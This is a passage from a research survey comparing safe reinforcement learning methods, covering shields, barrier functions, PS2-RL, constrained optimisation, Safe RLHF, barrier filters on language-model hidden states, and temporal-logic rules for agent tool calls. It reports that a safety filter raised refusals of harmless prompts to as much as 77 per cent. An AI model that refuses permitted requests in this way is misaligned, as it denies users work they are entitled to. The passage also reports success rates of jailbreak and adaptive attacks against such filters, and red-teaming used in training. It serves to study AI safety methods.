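A constant penalty was enough for the pendulum and the quadrotor, but its size can be hard to choose. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several values on a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot presses buttons. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the robot avoided triggering the shield above all else, and its performance dropped sharply. Thumm and Althoff also helped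 run the earlier comparison.

Thumm and colleagues' shield works like model predictive shielding, with a complete stop as the backup. It calculates all the space the robot and the obstacles could occupy until the robot has stopped, and allows the next step only if the robot's space never overlaps with the obstacles' space. They describe theirs as the first learning system on Safety Gym to guarantee zero violations. The shield requires a model of the robot and bounds on how the obstacles can move.

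The stops are safe but can be abrupt and take time. One remedy Thumm and colleagues tested was a PID-Lagrangian method, which treats each intervention as a cost and adjusts the penalty automatically. They note that this works "without any additional implementation effort". Their own two remedies check in advance whether an action might trigger a stop, then either pick another action at random or steer towards a nearby reachable point. They report that their approach, combined with the shield, produced high rewards and few interventions.

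Since the shield was there to prevent collisions in any case, the experiment compares ways of avoiding emergency stops, and doesn't test whether a Lagrangian method alone could keep the robot safe. It shows that a designer can combine both families, using a shield to prevent collisions and a cost limit to restrict how often the shield has to act.

### A barrier function built from a simulated recovery

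Yun and colleagues tested constrained optimisation directly against filters. Their own method, PS2-RL, uses a backup barrier function. Like model predictive shielding, this function gets its safe region from a simulated recovery, but it limits the action gradually, as other barrier functions do.

The backup controller has a fixed time T to bring the system into a small region called the base set, where a second controller is proven to keep it. For the braking car, these could again be the states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle. In each state x, the filter simulates the recovery and calculates

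h(x) = the smaller of (a) the lowest safety margin along the simulated path and (b) the margin inside the base set at time T.

With full braking as the backup and T = 4 seconds, the lowest margin from a starting distance of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s is 20 m, the same as under the earlier formula d − v²/10. A backup that braked at only 2.5 m/s² would need 80 m to stop, so the same state would count as unrecoverable.

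The filter also has to know how the present action affects the recovery. It calculates how each point on the simulated path would move if the present state changed slightly, and applies the barrier condition at every point. For the car, this gives

a ≤ α × gap(t)/t − 5 for every t up to T,

where gap(t) is the predicted gap after t seconds of full braking. With α = 0.5, the limit at t = 2 is +2.5 m/s², because the predicted gap is 30 m. At t = 4 the predicted gap is 20 m and the limit is −2.5 m/s². The car must therefore brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, exactly as under the hand-derived barrier function.

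Full braking satisfies the condition whenever the predicted gaps are zero or more, so the filter always has an action that the brakes can deliver. By contrast, the high-order barrier function in the earlier section could require a deceleration of 10 m/s² from brakes that can deliver only 5 m/s².

### Learning the recovery and learning through the filter

PS2-RL trains in two phases, the first of which uses reinforcement learning to train the backup controller. A recovery that reaches the base set safely in N steps receives a reward of β to the power N, with β below 1, and one that leaves the safe set on the way receives zero. With β = 0.92, the reward is 0.43 for a recovery in 10 steps and 0.19 for one in 20. The reward favours fast recoveries because a recovery only counts if it finishes within T, and a longer T adds more conditions for the filter to check. As in model predictive shielding,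 the learned recovery needs no proof of its own.

The second phase trains the policy for the task itself, with the filter's quadratic program as the last layer of the neural network. Because the program is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one, so the policy learns from the effect of its proposals after projection. Yun and colleagues trained it with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and recorded only executed actions, which is consistent with the advice to use such records only with off-policy algorithms.

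Removing the filter from a trained quadrotor policy left no episode safe. Adding the filter only after training made every episode safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than when the policy was trained with it. So the filter provided the safety, and training with it in place improved the tracking.

### Two tracking tasks

In the first task, a simulated vehicle has to follow a path that weaves 2.5 m to either side of a lane's centre. The vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre and keep its heading within 60 degrees of straight ahead. In the second task, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop whose top is at 3.5 m while staying under a 3 m ceiling. Neither system can follow its path exactly without breaking a limit.

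Yun and colleagues ran eight methods on both tasks. Two were plain SAC with a fixed penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each unsafe step. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero. CBF-RL, which its designers run without a filter after training, kept its filter here. The others were model predictive shielding and two versions of PS2-RL, one with a hand-designed backup and one with the learned backup. The team trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if no step broke a limit. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the path, averaged over the middle half of the ten runs.

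| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
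| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

In the lane task, a vehicle that ignored the path and drove straight down the middle would have an error of 1.77 m. One that followed the path wherever it could and kept to the 1.8 m limit elsewhere would have an error of about 0.35 m, the lowest possible for a safe policy. Compared with these figures, CBF-RL hardly followed the path, although it was safe. CPO did worse than driving straight and was unsafe in more than a third of its episodes. Of the methods that were always safe, PS2-RL with the learned backup came closest to the lowest possible error.

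CBF-RL's poor tracking came from its barrier functions. Yun and colleagues computed the vehicle's barrier function by sum-of-squares programming, and it was overcautious. The quadrotor needed a high-order barrier function. Thrust affects the quadrotor's height sooner than rotation does, so the barrier condition contained only thrust, and the filter could not turn the quadrotor away from the ceiling.

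The learned backup accounts for most of the gap between the two versions of PS2-RL. In the lane task, replacing the hand-designed backup with the learned one raised the share of states in the test region from which the vehicle could recover from 23 to 33 per cent. For the quadrotor, the share rose from 60 to 84 per cent overall and from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent close to the ceiling. In a separate test with a longer recovery time, the learned backup covered 98 per cent of the largest control-invariant set at one vehicle speed, as calculated by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

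Model predictive shielding also has a safety proof, but 2.2 per cent of its lane episodes were unsafe. Yun and colleagues attribute this to rapid switching between the policy and the recovery at the edge of the safe region. A proof about a method doesn't necessarily cover every implementation of it.

### The heavy penalty

Plain SAC with a penalty of 1,000 needs no model, base set or multiplier, yet it was safe in all 10,000 lane episodes. In the loop task it failed in about one episode in a thousand, and its worst violation was 4 mm. Its position error there was smaller than that of PS2-RL with the hand-designed backup, though the two confidence intervals overlap. In these tests, the model and the certified base set added little measured safety over the penalty. They did provide a safety proof, and with a learned backup the error was about half that of plain SAC.

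The proof still has value, because a thousand episodes without a failure show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that a policy fails in fewer than 0.3 per cent of episodes. And the penalty worked because its size happened to suit both tasks. With a penalty of 1, almost every lane episode was unsafe, and Yun and colleagues tested no values between 1 and the one that worked.

A fixed penalty beat the Lagrangian method, which is designed to find the right penalty, probably because the cost limit was zero. Measured costs are never negative, so under the standard update the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. With enough training, a Lagrangian method should also end up with a very heavy penalty, but SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier may not have risen far enough in the lane task's one million training steps. Its results also varied greatly from run to run. The 95 per cent confidence interval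 for its share of safe lane episodes runs from 0 to 67 per cent, and at least one of the ten policies was never safe.

### Conditions that favoured the filter

Yun and colleagues designed PS2-RL, chose the tasks and ran the rival methods themselves. For shared settings, such as network size and learning rate, they gave the rival methods the values chosen for PS2-RL. They tried a range of settings for CBF-RL but describe no such search for CPO or SAC-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues showed how much Lagrangian methods depend on tuning, so the figures of 30.0 and 58.6 per cent are better read as results for one configuration than as the best SAC-Lagrangian can do.

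The results also depend on the reference paths. In the lane task, the path is outside the permitted zone almost half the time, so reward and safety conflict during much of every episode. SAC-Lagrangian tracked the path about as closely as PS2-RL, but it violated the limits to do so, straying on average 0.4 m beyond a limit at the worst point of an episode. The difference between the methods could be much smaller in a task where the rewarding route is mostly safe. However, a designer would want a cost limit of zero for a wall or a ceiling, and neither constrained method came near meeting it.

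The filter also used the same deterministic equations as the simulator, so the main assumption of the safety theorem was true by construction. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian had to learn everything from rewards and costs. PS2-RL would be as vulnerable to worn brakes as the other model-based methods, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera input and hardware tests to future work.

The base set was easier to provide. In the lane task it reached only 0.21 m to either side of the centre, and a standard linear controller was enough to certify it. The learned backup then extended the safe region beyond it.

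The guarantee does not cover all of the training either. The backup learns partly by leaving the safe set during practice recoveries. For the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues trained a policy without any protection, to find useful starting states for the recoveries and to give the final policy a head start. This is harmless in a simulator, which a designer who has the equations of motion can build, but a machine that did this training on real hardware would crash.

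The computing requirements were modest. On a single graphics processor, the backup took 14 minutes to train for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, and the task policy took 4.35 and 12.75 hours respectively. Each decision took less than a millisecond, well within the 20 milliseconds between the quadrotor's control actions. Yun and colleagues added two side walls to the loop task, which nearly tripled the number of conditions in the filter. Training then took 13 per cent longer, and all 10,000 test episodes were safe.

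### Learned shields without a model

In the PS2-RL experiments, the filters, unlike constrained optimisation, put safety in a separate component and had a model. Sauer's (2025) master's thesis at Saarland University, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, comes closer to separating the effects of these two differences, because the shields in its comparison are learned.

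A learned shield is a safety filter trained from data. Sauer points out that writing a shield by hand or deriving it from the environment requires knowledge of the environment. A learned shield doesn't need this knowledge, but it is less accurate. For the braking car, it would need data from crashes, or at least near misses, to learn which actions to block at 60 m and 20 m/s, and there would be no proof that it blocks all of them.

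Sauer's thesis compares CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with SEditor, in which a second trained policy edits the actions of the first, and with two versions of SPICE, which checks actions against a learned model of the environment. Plain PPO served as an unconstrained baseline. The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium and a set of simpler static environments. Sauer examined safety both during training and in the trained policies, and analysed the results statistically.

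Sauer's main finding is that either class can be effective at preventing unsafe behaviour, depending on the environment and the task. Sauer also found that the balance between reward and safety was hard to strike and could change greatly with the hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training. A ranking of two algorithms may therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned. Sauer tuned the algorithms before the main evaluation, using a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task and a task called MidObstacle.

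Sauer's master's thesis covers only a handful of algorithms and can't settle the question, but it is a useful check on Yun and colleagues' results because Sauer set out to compare existing methods rather than promote a new one. Neither constrained optimisation nor shields without a model had a consistent advantage over the other, which suggests that much of PS2-RL's advantage came from its knowledge of the dynamics. Like constrained optimisation, a learned shield can do without a model, if the designer gives up the proof.

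## Constrained optimisation in language-model training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding decision problem, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The designer therefore knows the transitions exactly but has no safe set, because no formula separates harmful texts from harmless ones. There is also no equation that predicts what a reader will do with a text.

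*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on people's preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In the standard version, one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two can conflict, as when a refusal is harmless but unhelpful.

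### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

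The workers agreed with each other on 69 per cent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 per cent of the safety rankings. When they had to give one overall ranking instead, they agreed on 62 per cent.

A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings to score each answer. It predicts that people will prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88 per cent of the time.

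A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, not the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. The safety labels set that point at zero, because training also pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The answers with a cost of zero or less are then a learned substitute for the safe set.

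### The constraint and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first stated the goal as maximising the expected reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer the model might give. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The safety margin d was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so those two rounds required an average cost of −3 or less. A further penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

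The algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian with a modified multiplier update:

ln λ ← ln λ + ηλ(E[C] + d).

Using the logarithm keeps λ above zero. Suppose λ is 1 and η is 0.04, its value in the later rounds. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22, and if it is 5 below, λ falls to 0.82.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, the crowdworkers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the training set. The first cost model correctly classified 96 per cent of its test answers as safe or unsafe, but the second only 85 per cent.

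### How far harmful answers fell

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the red-team prompts.

These figures come from a small 2023 model that answered single questions and had little prior safety training. They also reflect the combined effect of the cost limit, the new labels and the red-team prompts, so the improvement is not due to the limit alone. Harm outside the 14 categories would have counted as safe.

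In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier's effect better by replacing it with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 and using GPT-4 to judge the results. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but still improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

### Labels as external knowledge

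Safe RLHF needs no dynamics model, safe set or backup controller, but Dai and colleagues had to define the 14 harm categories and write two guides for the crowdworkers. They kept 70 of about 200 candidates, each of whom had to match at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers in a test. They describe the financial costs as substantial.

So the researchers did write a specification, but for people to interpret. Crowdworkers used their judgement where the written definitions left gaps, and the cost model learned from those judgements. This is also external knowledge, but it is harder to check than a formula for stopping distance. An engineer can measure whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s², whereas a cost model's errors may occur on any kind of prompt. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds still misclassified 14 per cent of its test answers. If the cost model gives a harmful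 answer a low cost, the language model can meet the limit and still cause harm.

In language-model training, constrained optimisation needs less formal knowledge than control-based or formal methods, but not obviously less knowledge overall. Its advantage is that it can use human judgements that nobody knows how to express as a formula.

### Cheaper training and stronger guarantees

Much of the later work tries to reduce the computing resources the method needs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a safety constraint to DPO because training with PPO and a multiplier was unstable and took a lot of computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also criticises how much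 memory and computation Safe RLHF needs, since it trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model.

SafeDPO is simpler still. According to *BSO* (2026), it finds pairs in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one and reverses the preference. It then trains on the corrected pairs with an added safety margin, which *BSO* describes as a heuristic. This keeps the safety labels but removes the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

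Other successors offer stronger guarantees, though these still concern expected costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its two algorithms converge to the best policy for a CMDP that covers continuing conversations. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy run during training meets the harmlessness constraints, including policies run only to collect feedback.

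### What an average cost can hide

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives an example in which one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

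Peng and colleagues also tested a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer. They then replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), which raises the average in the example to 2.5, above the limit. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell during training.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked at the most severe answers. Their method compares the whole distribution of costs for the model being trained with that of the model before reinforcement learning, and can give more weight to the highest costs. They trained the open three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and with seven versions of their method.

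One version considered only the highest costs. Compared with Safe RLHF, it reduced the average cost of the worst answers but raised the average over all answers. Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost had therefore left severe answers that a different objective could reduce. This version produced 97 per cent safe answers, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. Four other versions that gave more weight to high costs reached 94 to 96 per cent. A version that weighted all costs equally reached 92 per cent, and one that focused on a single point in the cost distribution reached 88 per cent.

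This comparison used the cost model that had guided the training as its judge, so Chittepu and colleagues ran a second test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The version that considered only the highest costs beat Safe RLHF on 29 per cent of the prompts, lost on 25 per cent and tied on the rest. This is weak evidence of an improvement because each method had only three training runs, with large differences between them. Neither test measured real harm or extremely rare failures.

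### What developers have described

It is unclear whether any leading developer uses an explicit cost limit. Chittepu and colleagues describe standard practice as training with one reward model for both goals, or combining several reward models by rule of thumb. They cite papers including work from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but these date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show what the companies do now. The experiments with Safe RLHF and its successors described above used models with at most seven billion parameters.

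### Barrier functions for generated text

Control-based methods can use a classifier in place of a hand-written safe set. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a proof that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of a language model's weights. The controller adjusts one extra token placed before the prompt.

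Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a safety margin to this approach. They treat the text's passage through the network's layers as continuous motion and prove that the toxicity score stays below its threshold by at least the margin. The proof requires a smooth classifier, so the designer may have to use a smooth approximation of the real one. If the threshold is 0.5, the margin is 0.1 and the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03, the real classifier's score stays at or below 0.43.

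Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to the idealised model and the toxicity score, not to a language model in use. The idealised model leaves out the random sampling of tokens, for example. Their simulations also used only a small network. Even if the idealised model were exact, the proof would cover only the toxicity that the classifier detects.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on four open language models. The filter works on the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network. They train small neural networks to give positive values to the hidden states of safe answers and negative values to those of unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole answers, so every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening word.

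When the barrier value b is negative, the filter makes the smallest change to the hidden state's motion that satisfies

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0,

where u is the corrected motion. The filter can overwrite the hidden state directly, so it doesn't need a detailed model of how the state evolves. Since b is negative whenever the filter acts, a larger α forces a faster return to the safe region.

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned function if a simple approximation of the motion holds over one step. They acknowledge that this guarantee depends on how well the function captures the intended safety property, and that it doesn't extend to the generated text. The verification methods for neural barrier functions described earlier can't supply the missing guarantee, because they check a network against a known unsafe region and harmful text has no formal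 definition.

A separate classifier judged whether the test attacks had produced harmful answers. The attacks targeted kinds of harmful behaviour absent from the training data, but nine of the ten attack methods had also been used in training. The tenth, which adapted to the defence, was used only in the test. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model.

| Filter strength α | Nine known attacks: success | Adaptive attack: success | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | Mathematics score |
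|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Tran and colleagues chose 0.01 for their main comparison and report that the filter preserves the models' abilities. In mathematics, this held for three of the four models, which lost less than two percentage points, but Qwen2-1.5B lost almost half its score. The adaptive attack still succeeded 53 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 70 per cent without the filter.

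Like Safe RLHF, the filter requires examples with safety labels. The main difference is that the filter corrects the language model during text generation instead of during training.

### Formal rules for tool calls

Formal rules are easier to apply when a language model works as an agent, using software tools to send emails or search a database, for example. A program can read the name and inputs of each tool call exactly, without interpreting free text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives two examples of rules in temporal logic:

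G(¬auth → ¬access)

G(tool_call → X verify_output)

The first forbids access to data unless the agent has logged in. The second requires the agent to verify a tool's output in the step after each call.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Its central theorem is that every run that starts correctly and doesn't end in an error complies with the rules. The rules can refer to the outputs of earlier tool calls, but not to the current call's output, which doesn't exist until the tool has run. The designer has to write the rules and provide a reliable way to check each fact in them, but doesn't need a model of the language model.

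How much the theorem guarantees in practice depends on those facts. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to email anyone outside the company until a manager has approved the message. A program can check the address and the approval record without a learned classifier. Enforcing a rule against emailing confidential information, however, requires deciding what is confidential. A classifier could do this, but its mistakes would undermine the guarantee just as a cost model's do. An approved email can also contain false or harmful statements that neither rule covers.

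Stopping with an error resembles the car's full braking, but it isn't always safe. An agent that stops after taking money from one account but before paying it into another leaves the transfer incomplete. Stopping can also break a rule that requires a later step, such as verifying the output. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end this way.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) use a richer logic that can express time limits and refer to particular objects, so a rule could require approval for a specific file within the last hour. They studied records of tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. These records can show whether the rules detect a violation, but not what an agent would do after the system blocked its call.

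## Why constrained optimisation is used more

Constrained optimisation suits language models because people can label harmful answers but can't define them in a formula. Engineers can often write down how a car or a robot moves, so control-based and formal methods are also options for those systems. Many researchers still describe constrained optimisation as the most common approach, and the usual explanation is that it requires less from the designer.

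### The argument and its sources

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. They divide the field into control-based, formal and constrained methods. They argue that Lyapunov functions, their main example of control theory, require a system model to define, and that few suit general problems. They also argue that formal methods need someone to supply external knowledge to define the safe states and actions, which may be difficult in real applications. They write that constrained methods have gained attention through "their relative maturity and broad applicability".

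The argument takes up two paragraphs in a paper that introduces PCRPO, the constrained method that combines conflicting reward and cost gradients. Those paragraphs cite examples of each family but give no count of papers or users and no test comparing the families. The objection to Lyapunov functions is also too broad, because the methods cited, by Chow and colleagues, can run on a cost signal without equations of motion, though they then lose their exact guarantee.

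Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage of soft constraints over probabilistic and hard guarantees is that they do not need an explicit model. They see high potential for soft-constraint methods where unsafe actions do no major damage, a condition that Gu and colleagues do not attach to their argument.

Researchers who work on control-based methods agree that these methods are demanding. Magliano and colleagues, who were improving one, called them "usually not plug-and-play". Guerrier and colleagues, who surveyed barrier functions, say that constructing one often requires extensive domain knowledge. Neither group had an interest in making constrained optimisation look better, so their statements are stronger evidence than those of PCRPO's designers.

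### What researchers mean by the most common approach

Several groups, including some that prefer filters, say constrained methods are used more. Yun and colleagues call soft-constrained policy optimisation the predominant approach. Wachi and colleagues call the constrained criterion "prevalent". Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, say that the most common way to model safety is to limit expected total costs in a CMDP.

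The popularity of CMDPs doesn't show how many people use Lagrangian methods or CPO, because a CMDP is a way to state a problem, and a designer can solve it with a multiplier, a Lyapunov function or a filter. Magliano and colleagues list safety filters alongside constrained optimisation as methods built on CMDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues' survey has constrained MDPs in its title but also cites RL-CBF, Fisac and colleagues' reachability work and a paper on shielding.

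Krasowski and colleagues say that most safe reinforcement learning research treats safety as a soft constraint. But their soft constraints include plain reward penalties and rewards derived from temporal-logic formulas, neither of which needs a cost limit. Their claim could therefore be true even if only a minority of papers used constrained optimisation.

### Counting the papers

A systematic review that sorted every paper by family would show which family is used most. The closest to this is a search of Scopus and IEEE Xplore by Krasowski and colleagues, which found 620 distinct papers. They judged 160 relevant from titles and abstracts, and after reading those closely, they classed 47 as provably safe, their term for methods with hard guarantees.

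The 47 papers are about 8 per cent of the 620. Besides constrained methods, the other 573 would have included papers on reward penalties, probabilistic shields and verification after training, as well as papers outside the subject. At the last stage, 113 papers dropped out only because they did not meet the definition of provable safety. Krasowski and colleagues did not sort the rejected papers by family, because they were not trying to measure the whole field.

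The search terms would also have missed important papers on constrained optimisation. A title had to contain both "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". "Constrained Policy Optimization", the paper that introduced CPO, contains neither.

Among methods with hard guarantees, control theory is much more common than formal logic. Krasowski and colleagues list 21 provably safe methods that are not tied to one application, including their own. Fourteen verify actions with reachability analysis, barrier functions, predictive control or an invariant set, five use temporal logic or theorem proving, and two check linear constraints on the actions.

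In their 2022 review, Gu and colleagues cite 14 example works for primal-dual and trust-region methods (both forms of constrained optimisation), 13 for formal methods, nine for Lyapunov methods and nine for methods based on Gaussian processes. They chose these works as illustrations, so the counts can't show how common each family is, but they don't suggest a large majority for constrained optimisation either.

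### Software libraries

Constrained optimisation's lead is clearest in ready-made software. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of 33 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Sixteen of them modify a standard algorithm so that it respects a cost limit while it collects data, and nine of those sixteen use a multiplier. The other 17 include algorithms that plan with a learned model, some that learn from recorded data and some that restate the cost limit in another form. None of the 33 is a shield, a barrier function or a controller with a machine-checked proof.

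The OmniSafe library has since become slightly broader. Its online list, *Supported Algorithms*, includes three methods under the heading of control barrier functions, compared with 19 constrained algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment.

OmniSafe includes PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so a researcher who wants a baseline can run either without writing it. But OmniSafe's contents partly reflect its design. One of its two main components adapts algorithms to different kinds of CMDP, so a method that starts from equations of motion fits less naturally. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is just as one-sided in favour of shields, but that doesn't show that shields dominate.

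The sources also share authors. Shangding Gu is the first author of both the 2022 review and the 2024 paper, and Yaodong Yang is an author of both the review and OmniSafe. The sources' agreement that constrained methods are important is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Physical robots

Methods that enforce safety at every step have, however, been tested on hardware. Krasowski and colleagues list six of the 47 provably safe papers as including physical experiments, among them Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor study. Magliano and colleagues report that robotics and control researchers have put major effort into enforcing safety at every step, because methods that do so are close to real applications. The safety layer that they modify, ATACOM, has already kept a real robot within its constraints while the robot fine-tuned a policy for air hockey.

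There seems to be no comparable count for constrained optimisation, so we can't tell from these examples which family is used more on physical machines. But they do show that constrained optimisation's lead in libraries doesn't guarantee the same lead on robots.

The most common practice may not belong to any of the three families. According to Magliano and colleagues, most learning methods for walking and handling objects rely on domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator. For the braking car, each version might have different brakes or a different road surface. This can make the policy more robust to varied conditions, but it involves no cost limit or filter. Gu and colleagues say in their review that most applications of reinforcement learning are simulations that do not take safety into account.

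Constrained optimisation therefore plausibly dominates research on safe reinforcement learning, although the evidence is mainly expert judgement and the contents of one library. There is very little evidence that it dominates in deployed systems.

### What the designer must supply

The premise about external knowledge is easier to check, because each method's requirements follow from how it works. In the table, "Violations accepted" means the unsafe events that the designer must tolerate when the method works as intended.

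| Method | Model | Safe set | Backup controller | Cost signal | Cost limit | Violations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CRPO | None | None | None | Yes | Yes | Often many in training, then up to the limit on average |
| Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method, learned version | None | None | None, but a starting policy within the limit | Yes | Yes | Up to the limit on average, more if the networks err |
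| Learned shield | None | None | Depends on the design | Yes, or other labelled data | Depends on the design | Those needed for training data and those the shield misses |
| Shield from a logical rule | Every possible outcome, on a finite grid | Logical rule | None | No | No | None |
| Probabilistic shield | Transition probabilities, or samples to estimate them | Labelled unsafe states | None | No | Risk threshold instead | Up to the threshold, per step or per run |
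| RL-CBF | Equations of motion, with the remaining error learned | Barrier function | None | No | No | Those outside the stated probability |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and a range of disturbances | Function that measures distance to danger | Computed from the model | No | No | None |
| Predictive safety filter | Equations of motion with error bounds | Yes, plus a terminal set | Yes, inside the terminal set | No | No | Those outside the stated probability |
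| Model predictive shielding, PS2-RL | Equations of motion | Yes, plus a small invariant set | Yes, partly learned | No | No | None |
| Justified Speculative Control | Equations of motion | Formula and loop invariant | A fallback for use after training | No | No | None |

Every "none" in the last column holds only if the model is correct. The table leaves out the reward, which every method needs, and the simulator, which most of them use for training.

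Constrained optimisation requires the fewest inputs, which supports the premise. A learned shield can require as few, but only if the designer gives up the proof. The last column shows what the designer gives up in exchange for fewer inputs.

The number of inputs doesn't measure how hard each one is to obtain. A signal that reliably detects every dangerous approach to a pedestrian fills only one cell of the table, but it may be much harder to build than a model of the brakes.

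### Adding a cost or building a certificate

Suppose a designer has a simulator of the braking car and a working PPO program. To add a cost limit, the designer makes the simulator return a cost of 1 whenever the car hits the obstacle. The program also needs a second network to predict future cost and the few changes that turn PPO into PPO-Lagrangian. OmniSafe already includes both and can start training from a single file.

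Constrained optimisation is convenient partly because Ji and colleagues built the OmniSafe library. They describe safe reinforcement learning algorithms as complex to implement, and say they built the library because no unified, maintained code existed. OpenAI had released code for four algorithms in 2019 but did not maintain it, and the software it depended on became obsolete. Researchers who started in 2021 would have found constrained optimisation less convenient than it is now.

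To use a barrier function, the same designer has to measure the weakest braking the car might have, derive the stopping distance from it and check that the car's controller updates often enough for the proof to hold. None of this is difficult for one car and one stationary obstacle.

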